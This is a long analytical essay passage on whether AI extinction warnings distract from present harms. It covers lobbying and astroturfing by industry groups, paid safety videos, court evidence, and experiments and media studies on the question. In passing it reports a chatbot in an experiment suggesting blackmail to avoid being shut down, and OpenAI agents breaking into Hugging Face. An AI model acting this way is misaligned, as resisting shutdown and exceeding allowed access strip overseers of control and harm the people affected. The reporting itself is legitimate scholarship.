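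Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, gave $25 million to the committee Leading the Future. Lovely's newsletter, Obsolete, reports close ties between the committee and OpenAI. Brockman took part in the first conversations about it, along with OpenAI's chief of global affairs, Chris Lehane, and a lobbyist for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Lehane says he helped to set it up and has since kept out of its decisions. OpenAI says that Brockman gave the money in a personal capacity, that the company doesn't fund or direct the committee, and that no outside group speaks for the company. Dave Kasten, a policy strategist in Washington, replied that congressional offices routinely say "OpenAI wants" and then describe what Leading the Future wants.

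Lovely is a critic of the company, and much of this comes from other critics. But nobody disputes Brockman's donation, and he told WIRED that his political giving served OpenAI's mission. An executive benefits from being able to disown a campaign that politicians still treat as his company's. The arrangement is a little like the cigarette makers' learned society, which ran its bills through a law firm, but it is less secretive because a super PAC has to name its donors.

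Its sister organisation, Build American AI, doesn't have to. In May 2026 the journalist Taylor Lorenz reported in WIRED that an agency working for it was offering social media personalities deals such as $5,000 for a TikTok video presenting China's progress in AI as a threat. The agency had invited Lorenz to take part. The Tech Oversight Project's *OpenAI, Palantir, Andreessen Horowitz-Funded Dark Money Network* (2026), a press release by a campaign group hostile to the companies, quotes the script. Creators were to say that if China wins, it could get personal data "from me and my kids" and take American jobs.

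The early recruits had audiences of left-leaning women interested in family and lifestyle. In April a family and sports influencer posted a video about how AI kept her organised that also mentioned building it in the United States, and a motherhood influencer told 412,000 followers that it was important to invest in American AI. Both labelled their posts as advertisements but did not say who had paid for them. The press release's title names OpenAI as a funder. OpenAI denies being one, but according to Obsolete, Build American AI's director had called the company a funder in a text message to a reporter.

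The script attributes two present harms, the loss of privacy and jobs, to losing a race with China, and it presents building faster as the remedy without denying that AI is dangerous. This is the argument from side effects that O'Connor and Freeborn described. China's progress is real, and some people who fear extinction, including Amodei, also worry about it. But the campaign uses it to oppose limits of any kind, which helps neither people who want privacy laws nor people who want laws on extinction risk.

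The campaign's methods are easier to judge. The Midas Project, a watchdog, found that a contractor paid by Build American AI was using AI-generated "journalists" to attack the industry's critics. Leading the Future said a supplier had done this without its knowledge and that it had ended the contract. Lorenz and the watchdog's Tyler Johnston then connected Build American AI to two accounts on X. One, "Doomers are dumb", mocked people who fear AI. The other, "John Doomer", posed as one of them and, two weeks before an attack on Altman's home, posted a picture of an assault rifle with a threatening caption. Lehane was among those who blamed the attack on incendiary talk by "doomers".

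Some of the "John Doomer" posts read like parody, including a boast about mailing dryer lint to technology companies to clog their cooling systems, and the connection doesn't show who approved the posts. But if the people who ran the account meant readers to take it seriously, it was worse than what the tobacco companies' hired experts did, since those experts at least argued their own side. It would also be the same kind of manufactured opinion that Sacks accused the other side of producing.

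### Paid videos about extinction

People who fear extinction also pay for videos, and more openly. The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 projects to make content on AI safety and plans to spend $100,000 a month, according to the Inquirer. ControlAI, a British non-profit, got just over 8,000 views on its own YouTube channel in 2025 and 2026, but 1.6 million on one video it paid another creator to make. ControlAI also sponsored an episode of the science programme SciShow. Hank Green, who made the episode, says he personally leans towards thinking it silly that AI would kill us.

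At $100,000 a month, the Future of Life Institute would take about twenty years to spend what Brockman gave Leading the Future. That comparison understates the safety movement's resources, since its donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars over the previous decade on research, training and institutions. Merve Hickok, who runs a non-profit concerned with fairness and accountability in AI, told the Inquirer that the money on both sides had polarised the field and undermined policy at a time when AI's effects on civil rights needed more attention. Her complaint applies the distraction charge to both the safety advocates and their industry opponents.

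The movement's campaign covers more than extinction. The Frame Fellowship, an eight-week programme in California, required creators to devote 60 per cent of their output to AI's effects on society, which could mean automation at work as well as catastrophe. One fellow mostly posts about jobs. But fear draws a bigger audience. Drew Spartz, who makes YouTube videos on AI safety, told the fellows about his film on an experiment in which a chatbot suggested blackmail to avoid being shut down. The film flopped until he changed "blackmail" in the title to "murder", a detail he had found deep in the research paper, and then it got 10 million views.

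The paper did contain that detail, so this is selective emphasis rather than invention. The cigarette makers used radon and the nuns in the same way. The two cases differ in what the funders believe. Jeffrey Ladish, a former Anthropic engineer who spoke at the same event, introduces himself to strangers in bars by telling them he thinks we might all die. Nobody has found him or his funders saying the opposite in private.

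### What the court files show

As with tobacco, a lawsuit is the most likely way to find out whether an AI company's private papers contradict its public statements. The most promising so far was Musk's case against OpenAI. Musk had given about $38 million when OpenAI was a non-profit, accused Altman and Brockman of enriching themselves by abandoning its mission, and asked for $134 billion (Legum, 2026, *The humiliating cross-examination of Elon Musk*). The jury rejected his claims in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*).

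The suit made years of private emails public. In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that if it was going to happen, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. In 2017 Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, told Altman and Musk that the company existed partly to avoid a dictatorship by whoever controlled the technology. These emails express the same fears the founders were voicing in public, whereas a judge found that Philip Morris's private statements contradicted its public ones. The emails are imperfect evidence, because Altman was writing to a rich man who was known to fear AI and whose money he wanted.

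In 2017 Amodei hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. Hedley gave executives a presentation on how to avoid a "catastrophic" arms race by building a coalition of AI companies. Years later he told The New Yorker, in an interview that Alexander quotes, that Brockman kept returning to how they could raise more money and win. Hedley's recollection suggests that the danger bored Brockman, not that he secretly disbelieved in it, and it is consistent with Brockman's later funding of Leading the Future.

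Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, gave the most damaging testimony at the trial. She said under oath that Altman had falsely told her the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety board (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury*). Her account does not show whether Altman believes AI could cause human extinction, but it is a good reason not to take his word for what he believes. It also shows that a company can warn the public about a danger while handling it carelessly itself.

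The counter-charge lacks evidence that anyone who denies the danger in public has admitted it in private. Zuckerberg's request to Musk shows that he wanted to keep lawmakers calm, not that he secretly feared AI. Several people have told reporters that Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, thinks AI could replace humanity and calls efforts to prevent it sentimental, but Page has made no public statement that this would contradict. OpenAI would be the best place to look, since its chief executive softened his warnings in the same period that the company opposed SB 1047. But Musk's lawyers, in his suit against OpenAI, were trying to prove that its founders had betrayed a charity, so they had little reason to ask what its lobbyists believed about extinction the summer they opposed the bill.

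## Experiments on extinction headlines and concern about present harms

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), two political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether extinction warnings make ordinary people worry less about present harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* describes three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. They conclude that the warnings do not have this effect, but one of their results fits that conclusion badly.

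### Five headlines and three questions

Hoes and Gilardi randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with their opening lines. One group's headlines presented AI as a catastrophic threat, another's described present harms, and the third's described AI's benefits. The control group read no headlines. Real headlines differ in tone and political slant as well as subject, so Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite them in the style of The New York Times. Any difference between the groups should then come from what the headlines were about.

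Study 1 had 3,000 American participants on 1 February 2024. Study 2 had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons that May, and Study 3 had 4,800 Americans in June. All the participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and nobody could take part twice.

Study 1 measured what Hoes and Gilardi call capability, asking people how likely they thought it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" each problem. They then realised that this wording might mix up how probable a problem is with how bad it would be, so Study 2 measured likelihood (whether it would happen within ten years) and impact (how significant it would be if it did) separately. Study 3 measured all three. In the first two studies, each person rated one randomly chosen statement of each kind, such as one about catastrophe and one about a present harm. In the third, each person rated all the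 statements.

In Study 3, people in every group rated present harms higher than catastrophe on capability and likelihood, but rated the two about equally on impact. The equal impact ratings are odd if people took the question literally, since hardly anything could have more impact than a catastrophe for the whole species. Perhaps people gave lower impact ratings to outcomes they found hard to believe, in which case the impact question partly measured likelihood.

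### What the headlines changed

The table gives the effect of the extinction headlines compared with no headlines. A positive number means that people who read the extinction headlines gave higher ratings.

| What people rated | Study | Scale | Effect | P-value | Adjusted P-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe: capability | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | below 0.005 | below 0.005 |
| Catastrophe: capability | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | below 0.005 | 0.01 |
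| Catastrophe: capability | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| Present harms: capability | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.005 | below 0.005 |
| Present harms: capability | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| Present harms: capability | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.27 | 0.56 |
| Present harms: likelihood | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.03 | 0.37 |
| Present harms: likelihood | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
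| Present harms: impact | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | below 0.005 | 0.051 |
| Present harms: impact | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.45 | 0.67 |

The P-value is the chance of a result at least this far from zero if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses before collecting their data. At the usual 5 per cent threshold, 69 tests would produce three or four false positives on average even if no headline had any effect, so the researchers also adjusted the P-values for the number of tests.

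The extinction headlines clearly strengthened people's belief that AI could cause a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Six of the seven estimated effects on concern about present harms are also positive, as one would expect if fear of one AI risk spreads to others. But only the Study 1 result holds after the adjustment, and that study used the muddled question.

### The fall in Study 2

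The seventh estimate comes from Study 2, where people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale than people who had read nothing. The adjusted P-value was 0.051, just above the conventional cut-off of 0.05. A slightly lower value would have meant a statistically significant distraction effect in one of the three studies. Hoes and Gilardi call the result a "trend toward decreased impact" and point out that Study 3 did not reproduce it.

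Study 3 found a rise of 0.11 with a P-value of 0.45. Those two numbers are enough to work out a margin of error. A P-value of 0.45 means that the estimate lies about 0.76 standard errors from zero (the standard error is the typical size of the chance error in an estimate), so one standard error is 0.11 / 0.76, or about 0.146. The 95 per cent interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate:

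0.11 ± 1.96 × 0.146 = −0.18 to 0.40

Study 3 is good evidence against a fall of more than about 0.18 points, which is what you'd see if 18 people in every hundred lowered their rating by one point and the rest didn't change theirs. Smaller falls are still possible, as is a rise of up to 0.40. This interval is wider than I'd expect from 4,800 participants. With about 1,200 people in each group, it would be narrower even if everyone had picked numbers from one to ten at random, so probably only some of them answered the impact question.

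The same calculation for Study 2 gives an interval from −0.71 to −0.13 at its widest, which barely overlaps with Study 3's. If the true effect were the same in both studies, chance would produce a gap this large about one time in ninety. Differences between the studies could explain the gap, since half of the Study 2 sample was British and each person rated only one present harm. But the fall is the most striking of many results, and starting a comparison from the most striking result always makes chance look like a less likely explanation than it is.

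Someone who trusted the two studies equally could average them, weighted by precision, and get a change of about −0.15 points, with an interval from −0.35 to 0.06. On this evidence, extinction headlines might slightly reduce how much people think present harms matter, or have no effect. A large reduction looks unlikely.

The headlines also had little effect on fear of catastrophe, raising it by only 0.31 points on the ten-point capability scale in Study 3. The interval for the matching change in concern about present harms runs from −0.11 to 0.39. This rules out a one-for-one trade, in which that concern would have fallen by 0.31, but not a loss about a third as large as the gain. If a stronger warning raised fear of catastrophe by three points, a loss of a third would be a whole point, but these experiments didn't test a warning that strong.

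### Belief and attention

All three questions measured what people believed about AI, whereas the distraction charge is mostly about attention. Someone who has spent a month reading about rogue machines might not have thought about hiring software once, yet still say that biased hiring is likely when a survey question reminds them of it. The likelihood question is also an insensitive measure, because many present harms were already happening and a well-informed person had no reason to change their answer after reading about extinction.

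The extinction headlines in the experiment also didn't displace other news, because the comparison group read none. In a newspaper, a story about extinction might replace one about a wrongful arrest, and readers would then never learn of the arrest. Hoes and Gilardi did have a group that read about present harms, and comparing that group with the extinction group comes closer to measuring the effect of an editor's choice between the two kinds of story. Their published regression results compare the extinction headlines with no headlines.

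Participants read five headlines in one sitting and answered questions immediately afterwards. People outside the experiment have been hearing about AI and extinction since 2023, from chief executives and Nobel laureates as well as newspapers, and small effects might add up over years or wear off within a day. The rewriting also made the headlines more sober than much of the coverage that annoys critics. Hoes and Gilardi finished collecting data in June 2024, more than two years before Jacob Coxon's resignation and Dario Amodei's call for a slowdown. At that time, many participants may have found extinction too far-fetched to compete with present harms for their concern.

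Their 19 outcomes went beyond beliefs to include whether participants would support and sign a petition for responsible AI development, whether they backed laws to govern AI, how important they thought other social problems were, and how they ranked AI's possible effects. The ranking comes closest to a real trade-off. Unfortunately, the article leaves the results for all of these to its appendix and data archive. Critics would learn more from a change in signatures or rankings than from a change of a tenth of a point in a rating.

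### How people have read the result

Hoes and Gilardi write in the body of the article that they found no "consistent evidence" that extinction narratives systematically distract people, but their title omits this qualification. In the University of Zurich's press release, *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes again qualified the claim, saying that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically" at the expense of alertness to present ones, a statement almost any critic could agree with.

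People on the safety side accepted the claim in the paper's title. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, says that Hoes checked the distraction claim and it "simply is not true". The post objects that Hoes called extinction warnings "sci-fi doom" when she announced the paper, and argues that any bias she had was against the people who give them. That makes it less likely that she skewed the analysis in their favour, but experiments with five headlines don't test what happens in a parliament. The post's title also overstates the data. Complements should rise together, but in Study 3 the rise in concern about present harms was too small to distinguish from chance after the adjustment.

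*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* contrasts Hoes and Gilardi with Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential agendas for governing AI can leave a "visibility gap" around documented harms. Both groups could be right, because governments can neglect harms that voters still take seriously.

### Making people choose

An experiment that makes people choose between messages is closer to how politics works. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) asked 1,063 Americans in October 2025 which messages about AI would make them most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: children, jobs, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, choosing the most and least compelling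 of four randomly selected messages each time, so they saw each message about three times. Pollsters call this method maximum difference scaling.

Jobs came first and children second. Existential risk came last overall, and last or second to last in most groups of the population. It ranked highest among 18- to 24-year-olds, at fourth of six. Each theme had only three messages, so a single bad one can greatly lower a theme's score. One line about an AI therapist that made its user doubt what was real did this to the mental health theme. Without that line, the theme's average was zero, meaning that people picked the other two messages as best about as often as worst.

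Trippenbach and colleagues work for campaign and communications organisations and want the public to demand laws against AI's gravest risks, including extinction, so they had no reason to want extinction to do badly as a theme. But they had a strategy to defend, because their earlier polling had already pointed them towards jobs and children, and they present the message test as validating that strategy.

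Trippenbach and colleagues explain the result partly by the theory that people who are reminded of death protect themselves by dismissing the message. The Zurich data don't fit this theory very well, since participants who read about extinction became more inclined to believe in it. People may accept a warning and still see nothing they could do about it. Their other explanation, that people respond to risks they can connect with their own lives, fits both sets of results.

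If extinction is the least stirring of six themes, it's hard to see how it could distract the public from worrying about their jobs. Campaigners who fear extinction also now have a practical reason to talk about present harms instead, which would be odd if extinction warnings were a distraction. But editors don't have to choose stories that make readers write to their representatives, so extinction stories can still fill the front page without moving anyone to act.

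Newer experiments have mostly tested whether warnings persuade people, without measuring their other effects. In March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke at Harvard for 13 minutes. The physicist Greg Kestin then put counterarguments to him for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports on the 89 people, out of roughly 180 present, who completed a survey before and after the event. Their average estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would end in extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. Among the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject, it rose by 12 percentage points. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates, and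 two lowered them.

The speaker is one of the two people who wrote up the results, and people who attend a talk about a book with that title are hardly typical. Without a comparison group, it is also impossible to tell how much of the rise came from politeness towards him. Still, an hour of argument seems to affect newcomers much more than five headlines do, so a talk would be a better test of whether extinction warnings distract from present harms. Kestin and Soares didn't ask about bias, fraud or jobs, but they could have run that test by adding two or three such questions and surveying a second group only before the talk.

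*Data for: Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?* (Zhang, 2026) describes an experiment with 635 Chinese adults that varied whether a warning about AI came from scientists, governments, AI companies, traditional media, science influencers or an AI. The study measured fear of AI, trust in AI and trust in science, so it can't show whether fear of one risk lowers concern about another. Its design would suit that question, though, because much of the distraction charge is about who gives the warning, and the Zurich headlines did not vary that.

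A short text can change what people want from governments. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) told some of 2,142 Americans about AI's environmental benefits. Those people became less supportive of regulation and more supportive of AI subsidies. If that shift was harmful, reassurance caused the harm. Timnit Gebru and her co-authors objected to utopian as well as apocalyptic claims about AI, and on this narrow point the evidence for their objection to the utopian claims is stronger.

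### The geoengineering parallel

Climate researchers have argued for years about a similar worry. Geoengineering means deliberately altering the climate to counteract warming, either by removing carbon dioxide from the air or by reflecting some sunlight back into space. Critics feared that discussing it would weaken support for cutting emissions. Economists call this kind of effect moral hazard, as when an insured shopkeeper may get careless about locking up. By one account, this fear explains why scientists and politicians said so little about geoengineering before 2006.

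Corner and Pidgeon (2014), in *Geoengineering, climate change scepticism and the 'moral hazard' argument*, note that people once had the same worry about adaptation, such as building flood defences, which is now an ordinary part of climate policy. They distinguish three forms of the worry: a person might cut their own efforts (individual moral hazard), other people might cut theirs (social), or politicians might drop other policies (political). The distraction charge divides in the same way, and the Zurich experiments bear only on the first form.

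In a study of geoengineering, 610 British people received a factsheet with a quotation from an invented expert, Professor North. In one version he feared that having geoengineering as a "Plan B" would distract everyone. In another he was delighted that people could go on driving and flying. People who were sceptical about climate change, better off, or more attached to wealth and status were more likely to say that geoengineering would reduce their own motivation to act on climate change. Members of environmental groups, and people who cared more about others' welfare, tended to say that it would make other people or politicians do less.

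These were opinions about what would happen, not measurements of behaviour. But the pattern gives people on both sides of the AI dispute reason to be a little wary of their intuitions. Those who cared most about the cause were the most convinced that other people would be distracted from it. Reading Professor North's warning also made people somewhat more likely to believe that others would be distracted. An editorial about distraction might likewise persuade its readers that the public is being distracted, even if the public's attention hasn't changed.

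Experiments on whether reading about geoengineering lowers support for cutting emissions have had mixed results. Raimi, Maki and colleagues (2019), in *Framing of Geoengineering Affects Support for Climate Change Mitigation*, found that it could do so among American conservatives and non-conservatives alike, depending on how the text framed geoengineering. Other teams found that it raised support for a carbon tax or made no difference.

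Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo (2024), in *Moral hazards and solar radiation management*, blamed some of the disagreement on method and tried to fix three weaknesses. They hid the purpose of the study by giving each of their 2,284 American participants texts on several contentious topics, including abortion and gene editing. They used two comparison groups, one that read about ordinary ways to tackle climate change and one that read about racism. The first group let them distinguish an effect of geoengineering from an effect of thinking about the climate at all. They also measured behaviour. Participants earned up to 30 pence by answering quiz questions and could give it to a climate charity, another charity or nobody, and they could click through to a real climate petition.

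| Group | Gave to the climate charity | Clicked on the climate petition | Support for a carbon tax (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read about reflecting sunlight | 15.4% | 15.3% | 3.71 |
| Read about cutting emissions | 14.3% | 16.2% | 3.81 |
| Read about racism | 14.8% | 15.8% | 3.80 |

None of these differences was statistically significant. Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo then ran an equivalence test, which checks whether the data can exclude effects above a chosen size. The data excluded changes of 5 percentage points or more in the chance of donating and 6 points or more in the chance of clicking on the petition. Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo call this strong evidence against a meaningfully large effect. But even with more than two thousand participants, the study could not rule out a fall of just under 5 points in donating. Only about 15 per cent of people donated, so a fall of that size would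 have lost the charity about a third of its donors.

The Zurich experiments have only some of these strengths. Participants who read headlines about AI and then answer questions about AI can tell what the survey is about. Comparison with a control group that read nothing also can't separate the effect of reading about extinction from the effect of reading any gloomy news about AI. The small rise in concern about present harms in Study 1 might therefore be due as much to gloomy news in general as to extinction.

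Merk and Wagner's *Presenting balanced geoengineering information has little effect on mitigation* (2024) reports a field experiment on Facebook with about 340,000 people. Adding geoengineering to a large American environmental group's messages neither won people over nor put them off, compared with its usual climate messages, except when the messengers or the framing were extreme. The Zurich studies used headlines rewritten in the style of The New York Times, which are far from extreme, so they could have missed an effect that only more extreme coverage of AI has.

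The two cases also differ in how a distraction would work. Geoengineering is a possible remedy, so people might worry less about climate change if they thought somebody could cool the planet. Extinction warnings offer no such reassurance. News of government tests for dangerous AI systems might reassure people, but none of these experiments examined its effect.

### The people who set the agenda

Commenting on the Facebook experiment in Anthropocene Magazine's *Does discussing geoengineering derail climate action?* (2024), Wagner says the big question is the role of vested interests, because public opinion matters "a lot less" than what they want. His point applies at least as well to AI. If he is right, researchers have mostly studied distraction among the public, where it would matter least.

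LSE's *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (2024) describes an experiment in which researchers emailed American legislators about AI policy. Some got a story about AI's effects on people, some got expert information, and a control group got only a description of the organisation and a link to its website. The stories were as persuasive as the expert information, though lawmakers might have been expected to prefer experts on a new and technical subject. This gives some support to critics who think vivid tales of extinction could sway legislators.

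It doesn't show that such stories draw attention away from other issues. The hearing-slot experiment with parliamentary aides would test that, and researchers could run a simpler version with legislators. They would email half of them a briefing on extinction and the other half a briefing on an unrelated topic, then count how many in each group accepted an invitation to an event on biased hiring software. With a few hundred legislators, only a large difference would be detectable.

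## Searches, news coverage and polls

Google search data, newspaper archives and polls record what people looked up, read about and worried about while the extinction warnings were spreading. Erich Grunewald seems to have been the first to use such records to test the distraction charge, in late 2023. He complained that people on both sides made confident claims about whether extinction talk distracted from present harms, and that almost nobody had checked.

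### The spring of 2023

Interest in extinction risk rose quickly that spring. OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March, the Future of Life Institute published its open letter on 22 March, and a week later Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in Time for shutting AI development down. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in early May, and the *Statement on AI Risk* followed on 30 May. Grunewald collected Google search figures for 14 topics connected with present harms. These included harms such as algorithmic bias, critics such as Emily Bender, and organisations such as the Algorithmic Justice League, which Joy Buolamwini founded.

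Simply comparing searches before and after would mislead, because GPT-4 increased searches for everything to do with AI. Grunewald therefore assumed a simple causal model in which general interest in AI raises interest in both extinction and each of the 14 topics, and interest in extinction may have its own effect on a topic. If nothing else connects them, he can hold general interest in AI constant and see whether searches for, say, algorithmic bias rise or fall as searches about extinction rise.

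He measured the effects in standard deviations, which describe how much a topic's searches typically vary. A rise of 0.3 standard deviations, which he calls relatively weak, would lift a topic from the 50th percentile of its usual range to the 62nd. The table gives half of his results. The last column compares searches after the surge with those between ChatGPT's launch and the surge.

| Topic | Estimated effect of a one-standard-deviation rise in interest in extinction | 95% interval | Change after the surge |
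|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright | −0.3 | −0.44 to −0.10 | +1.3 |
| "AI ethics" | −0.1 | −0.24 to −0.02 | +1.0 |
| Joy Buolamwini | −0.1 | −0.24 to 0.13 | +0.3 |
| Lethal autonomous weapons | +0.1 | −0.16 to 0.30 | −0.5 |
| Algorithmic bias | +0.2 | −0.03 to 0.39 | +0.5 |
| Algorithmic Justice League | +0.3 | 0.06 to 0.49 | +0.3 |
| Emily Bender | +0.4 | 0.20 to 0.59 | −0.1 |

Only four of the 14 intervals exclude zero. Those estimates show falls for copyright and "AI ethics" and rises for Bender and the Algorithmic Justice League.

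The copyright result gives the distraction charge the most support. Searches for copyright grew more than searches for any other topic, but the model suggests they would have grown even more without the interest in extinction. However, people look up copyright for many reasons unrelated to AI.

Bender's result is hard to interpret for a different reason. Reporters who wanted someone to disagree with Hinton could call her, and readers who then looked her up may have wanted to know more about the extinction argument. Searches for her name are therefore weak evidence of interest in data theft or energy use. Grunewald's figures on Twitter followers have the same problem. Critics who focus on present harms gained followers at least as fast during the surge as before, and Bender, Meredith Whittaker and Arvind Narayanan each had a sudden jump in followers around that time, but all three had publicly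 criticised the extinction warnings.

Grunewald calls the statistical evidence weak because his model is certainly incomplete. Other events probably affected both kinds of search. If a famous copyright lawsuit began in a month when few people were discussing extinction, the later decline in copyright searches would appear in the model as displacement.

He also checked whether the model produced sensible estimates for people who warn about extinction. It mostly did, but the effects were tiny: 0.1 for Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom, 0.2 for Max Tegmark, 0.3 for the computer scientist Stuart Russell and −0.1 for Paul Christiano. These results are less reassuring than he suggests. Yudkowsky had just warned in Time that AI endangered humanity. If the method can barely detect a link between interest in extinction and interest in Yudkowsky, an estimate near zero for Buolamwini is little evidence of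 whether the warnings reduced the attention she received.

Grunewald works in AI governance and places himself closer to the people who fear extinction than to their critics, though he did publish the copyright result. He also examined new policies and grants, and thought his evidence as a whole gave some reason to believe the warnings had not yet taken attention or resources from present harms. Swoboda and colleagues relied on this analysis two years later. Grunewald's analysis covers less than a year of extinction talk and ends before most of the events in this dispute.

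### What the newspapers covered

The belief that extinction dominates the news is older than ChatGPT. For *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, Chubb, Reed and Cowling (2022) interviewed 25 scholars in the summer of 2020. The scholars thought that the usual stories, in which AI either saves the world or takes it over, distracted the public from what the technology could actually do. Chubb and colleagues say they studied what the scholars believed about these stories, not the stories themselves. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, whose map of donors David Sacks used against the safety movement, similarly thinks that journalists' emphasis on extinction diverts attention from discrimination, inequality and AI's use of energy and water, according to Nieman Lab.

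For *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025), Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos gathered English-language news from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to pick out the articles that reported a negative effect of AI, summarise each effect and sort it into a category. That left 16,312 articles, many of which fell into more than one category.

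| Category | Share of the 16,312 articles |
|---|---|
| Societal risks, such as job losses and election fakes | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related risks, such as discrimination and privacy | 32.9% |
| Cognitive risks, such as relying on AI too much | 14.2% |
| Content safety, such as sexual images of real people | 8.3% |
| Existential risks | 7.2% |
| Environmental risks | 1.9% |

About 7 per cent of articles mentioned an existential risk, which in this study included AI starting a war as well as human extinction. Discrimination and bias alone appeared in 13 per cent. A critic might answer that existential risks still got more than half as much coverage as discrimination, even though only discrimination had already happened to people. The environment, which critics such as Bender often mention, got very little coverage.

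These shares are approximate. The researchers could retrieve the text of only about a quarter of the articles they found, mostly because of paywalls and dead links, so newspapers with paywalls are probably under-represented. They checked GPT-4o's choices against 1,060 summaries they had sorted by hand and found that the model had put about 15 per cent in a plainly wrong category. They kept only the categories for which it found at least 70 per cent of the right cases. Classification errors might move the 7 per cent figure for existential risks up or down by a point or two, but are unlikely to raise it to a third.

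The regional figures provide a rough test of whether the topics compete for coverage. African outlets gave existential risk the least coverage of any region and societal risks the most (55.6 per cent). Middle Eastern outlets were joint highest on existential risk (9 per cent) and gave societal risks unusually little coverage (43 per cent). This pattern looks like competition, but European outlets also reached 9 per cent on existential risk while covering both societal and legal risks slightly more than the world average. Six regions are too few to settle the question, and they differ in many ways besides their interest in extinction.

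The results also depend heavily on the choice of categories. In *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), the same three researchers sorted news from six countries using a different list, which had no separate category for extinction. They put it under "AI system safety, failures and limitations", which 20 per cent of the American articles mentioned. Within this category, left-leaning American outlets wrote mostly about chatbots that were unreliable or easy to trick, while right-leaning ones wrote about AI wiping out humanity. The 20 per cent figure is therefore a poor measure of extinction coverage.

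Counts of news coverage of present harms have the same weakness. Right-leaning outlets covered discrimination and toxicity more than any other outlets, in 36 per cent of their articles. Their examples included Google's image generator drawing America's founding fathers as people of colour. Left-leaning outlets wrote about mortgage software that turned down applicants of colour, and about the wrongful arrest of Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, after facial recognition software misidentified her as a carjacker. Counting both kinds of story together would overstate the attention given to the harms Buolamwini studies.

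In *Disappointment or hype?*, Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026) found that three leading American dailies also emphasised everyday uses and current impacts more than speculative futures, and that their tone was cautious. Paywalls tend to keep such papers out of the larger studies.

Piper and Pearman (2026), in *The Many Morals of AI*, used language models to extract the morals of 8,924 articles about AI from North America, China, India and the Middle East. The words that set North American coverage apart included "exploitation", "greed" and "bias", which are closer to Timnit Gebru's criticisms of AI than to Eliezer Yudkowsky's extinction warnings. North American coverage was also more negative. Piper and Pearman compared it with 4,000 articles that matched the same search but weren't about AI, such as articles about Air India. Among the North American articles, 41 per cent of these were negative,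 against 33 per cent of those about AI. Once they adjusted for this general negativity, the gap in cautionary morals between North America and the other regions shrank from 15 percentage points to 5. An increase in frightening stories about AI may therefore partly reflect an increase in frightening stories on all subjects.

All of these studies report shares for periods of two years or more, so they can't show what happened to stories about biased software in the week after the *Statement on AI Risk*. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026) mentions a more suitable scheme that Gilardi, one of the two researchers behind the Zurich experiments, developed with colleagues. The scheme sorts AI news into existential risk, immediate societal risks, balanced risks and "effective accelerationism", the view that faster progress is better. A researcher could test for displacement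 by counting the stories in each category every week.

### The surge of September 2026

AI extinction probably got more coverage in September 2026 than in 2023. By 9 September, a day after Jacob Coxon resigned, his post on X had more than 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). That figure covers only one website, and it can include repeat views and people who scrolled past.

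Critics were sure the coverage was excessive. Lennard (2026) wrote in The Intercept, in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, that presenting a choice between apocalypse and redemption encourages people to ignore data centres and AI weapons. Bode (2026), in *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'*, accused reporters of spending weeks telling the public, at the technology industry's prompting, that software was about to kill everybody. Neither counted stories, and nobody else appears to have published a count, so the claim that September's extinction coverage pushed out coverage of present harms is untested.

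The method of Allaham and colleagues would be a good start, with three changes. Researchers would need the text of articles behind paywalls. They would need to count stories by day or week, beginning well before Coxon's resignation, and to count unrelated news as a placebo. They would also need rules for stories that belong in both categories. For example, the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face did real damage to a company, and Coxon cited them as evidence that AI might cause extinction. Lennard's article is also hard to classify. It is about data centres and weapons, so a simple count would include it among the stories on present harms and treat it as evidence against its own argument. Perhaps that would be right, since the extinction coverage did lead The Intercept to publish an article about data centres.

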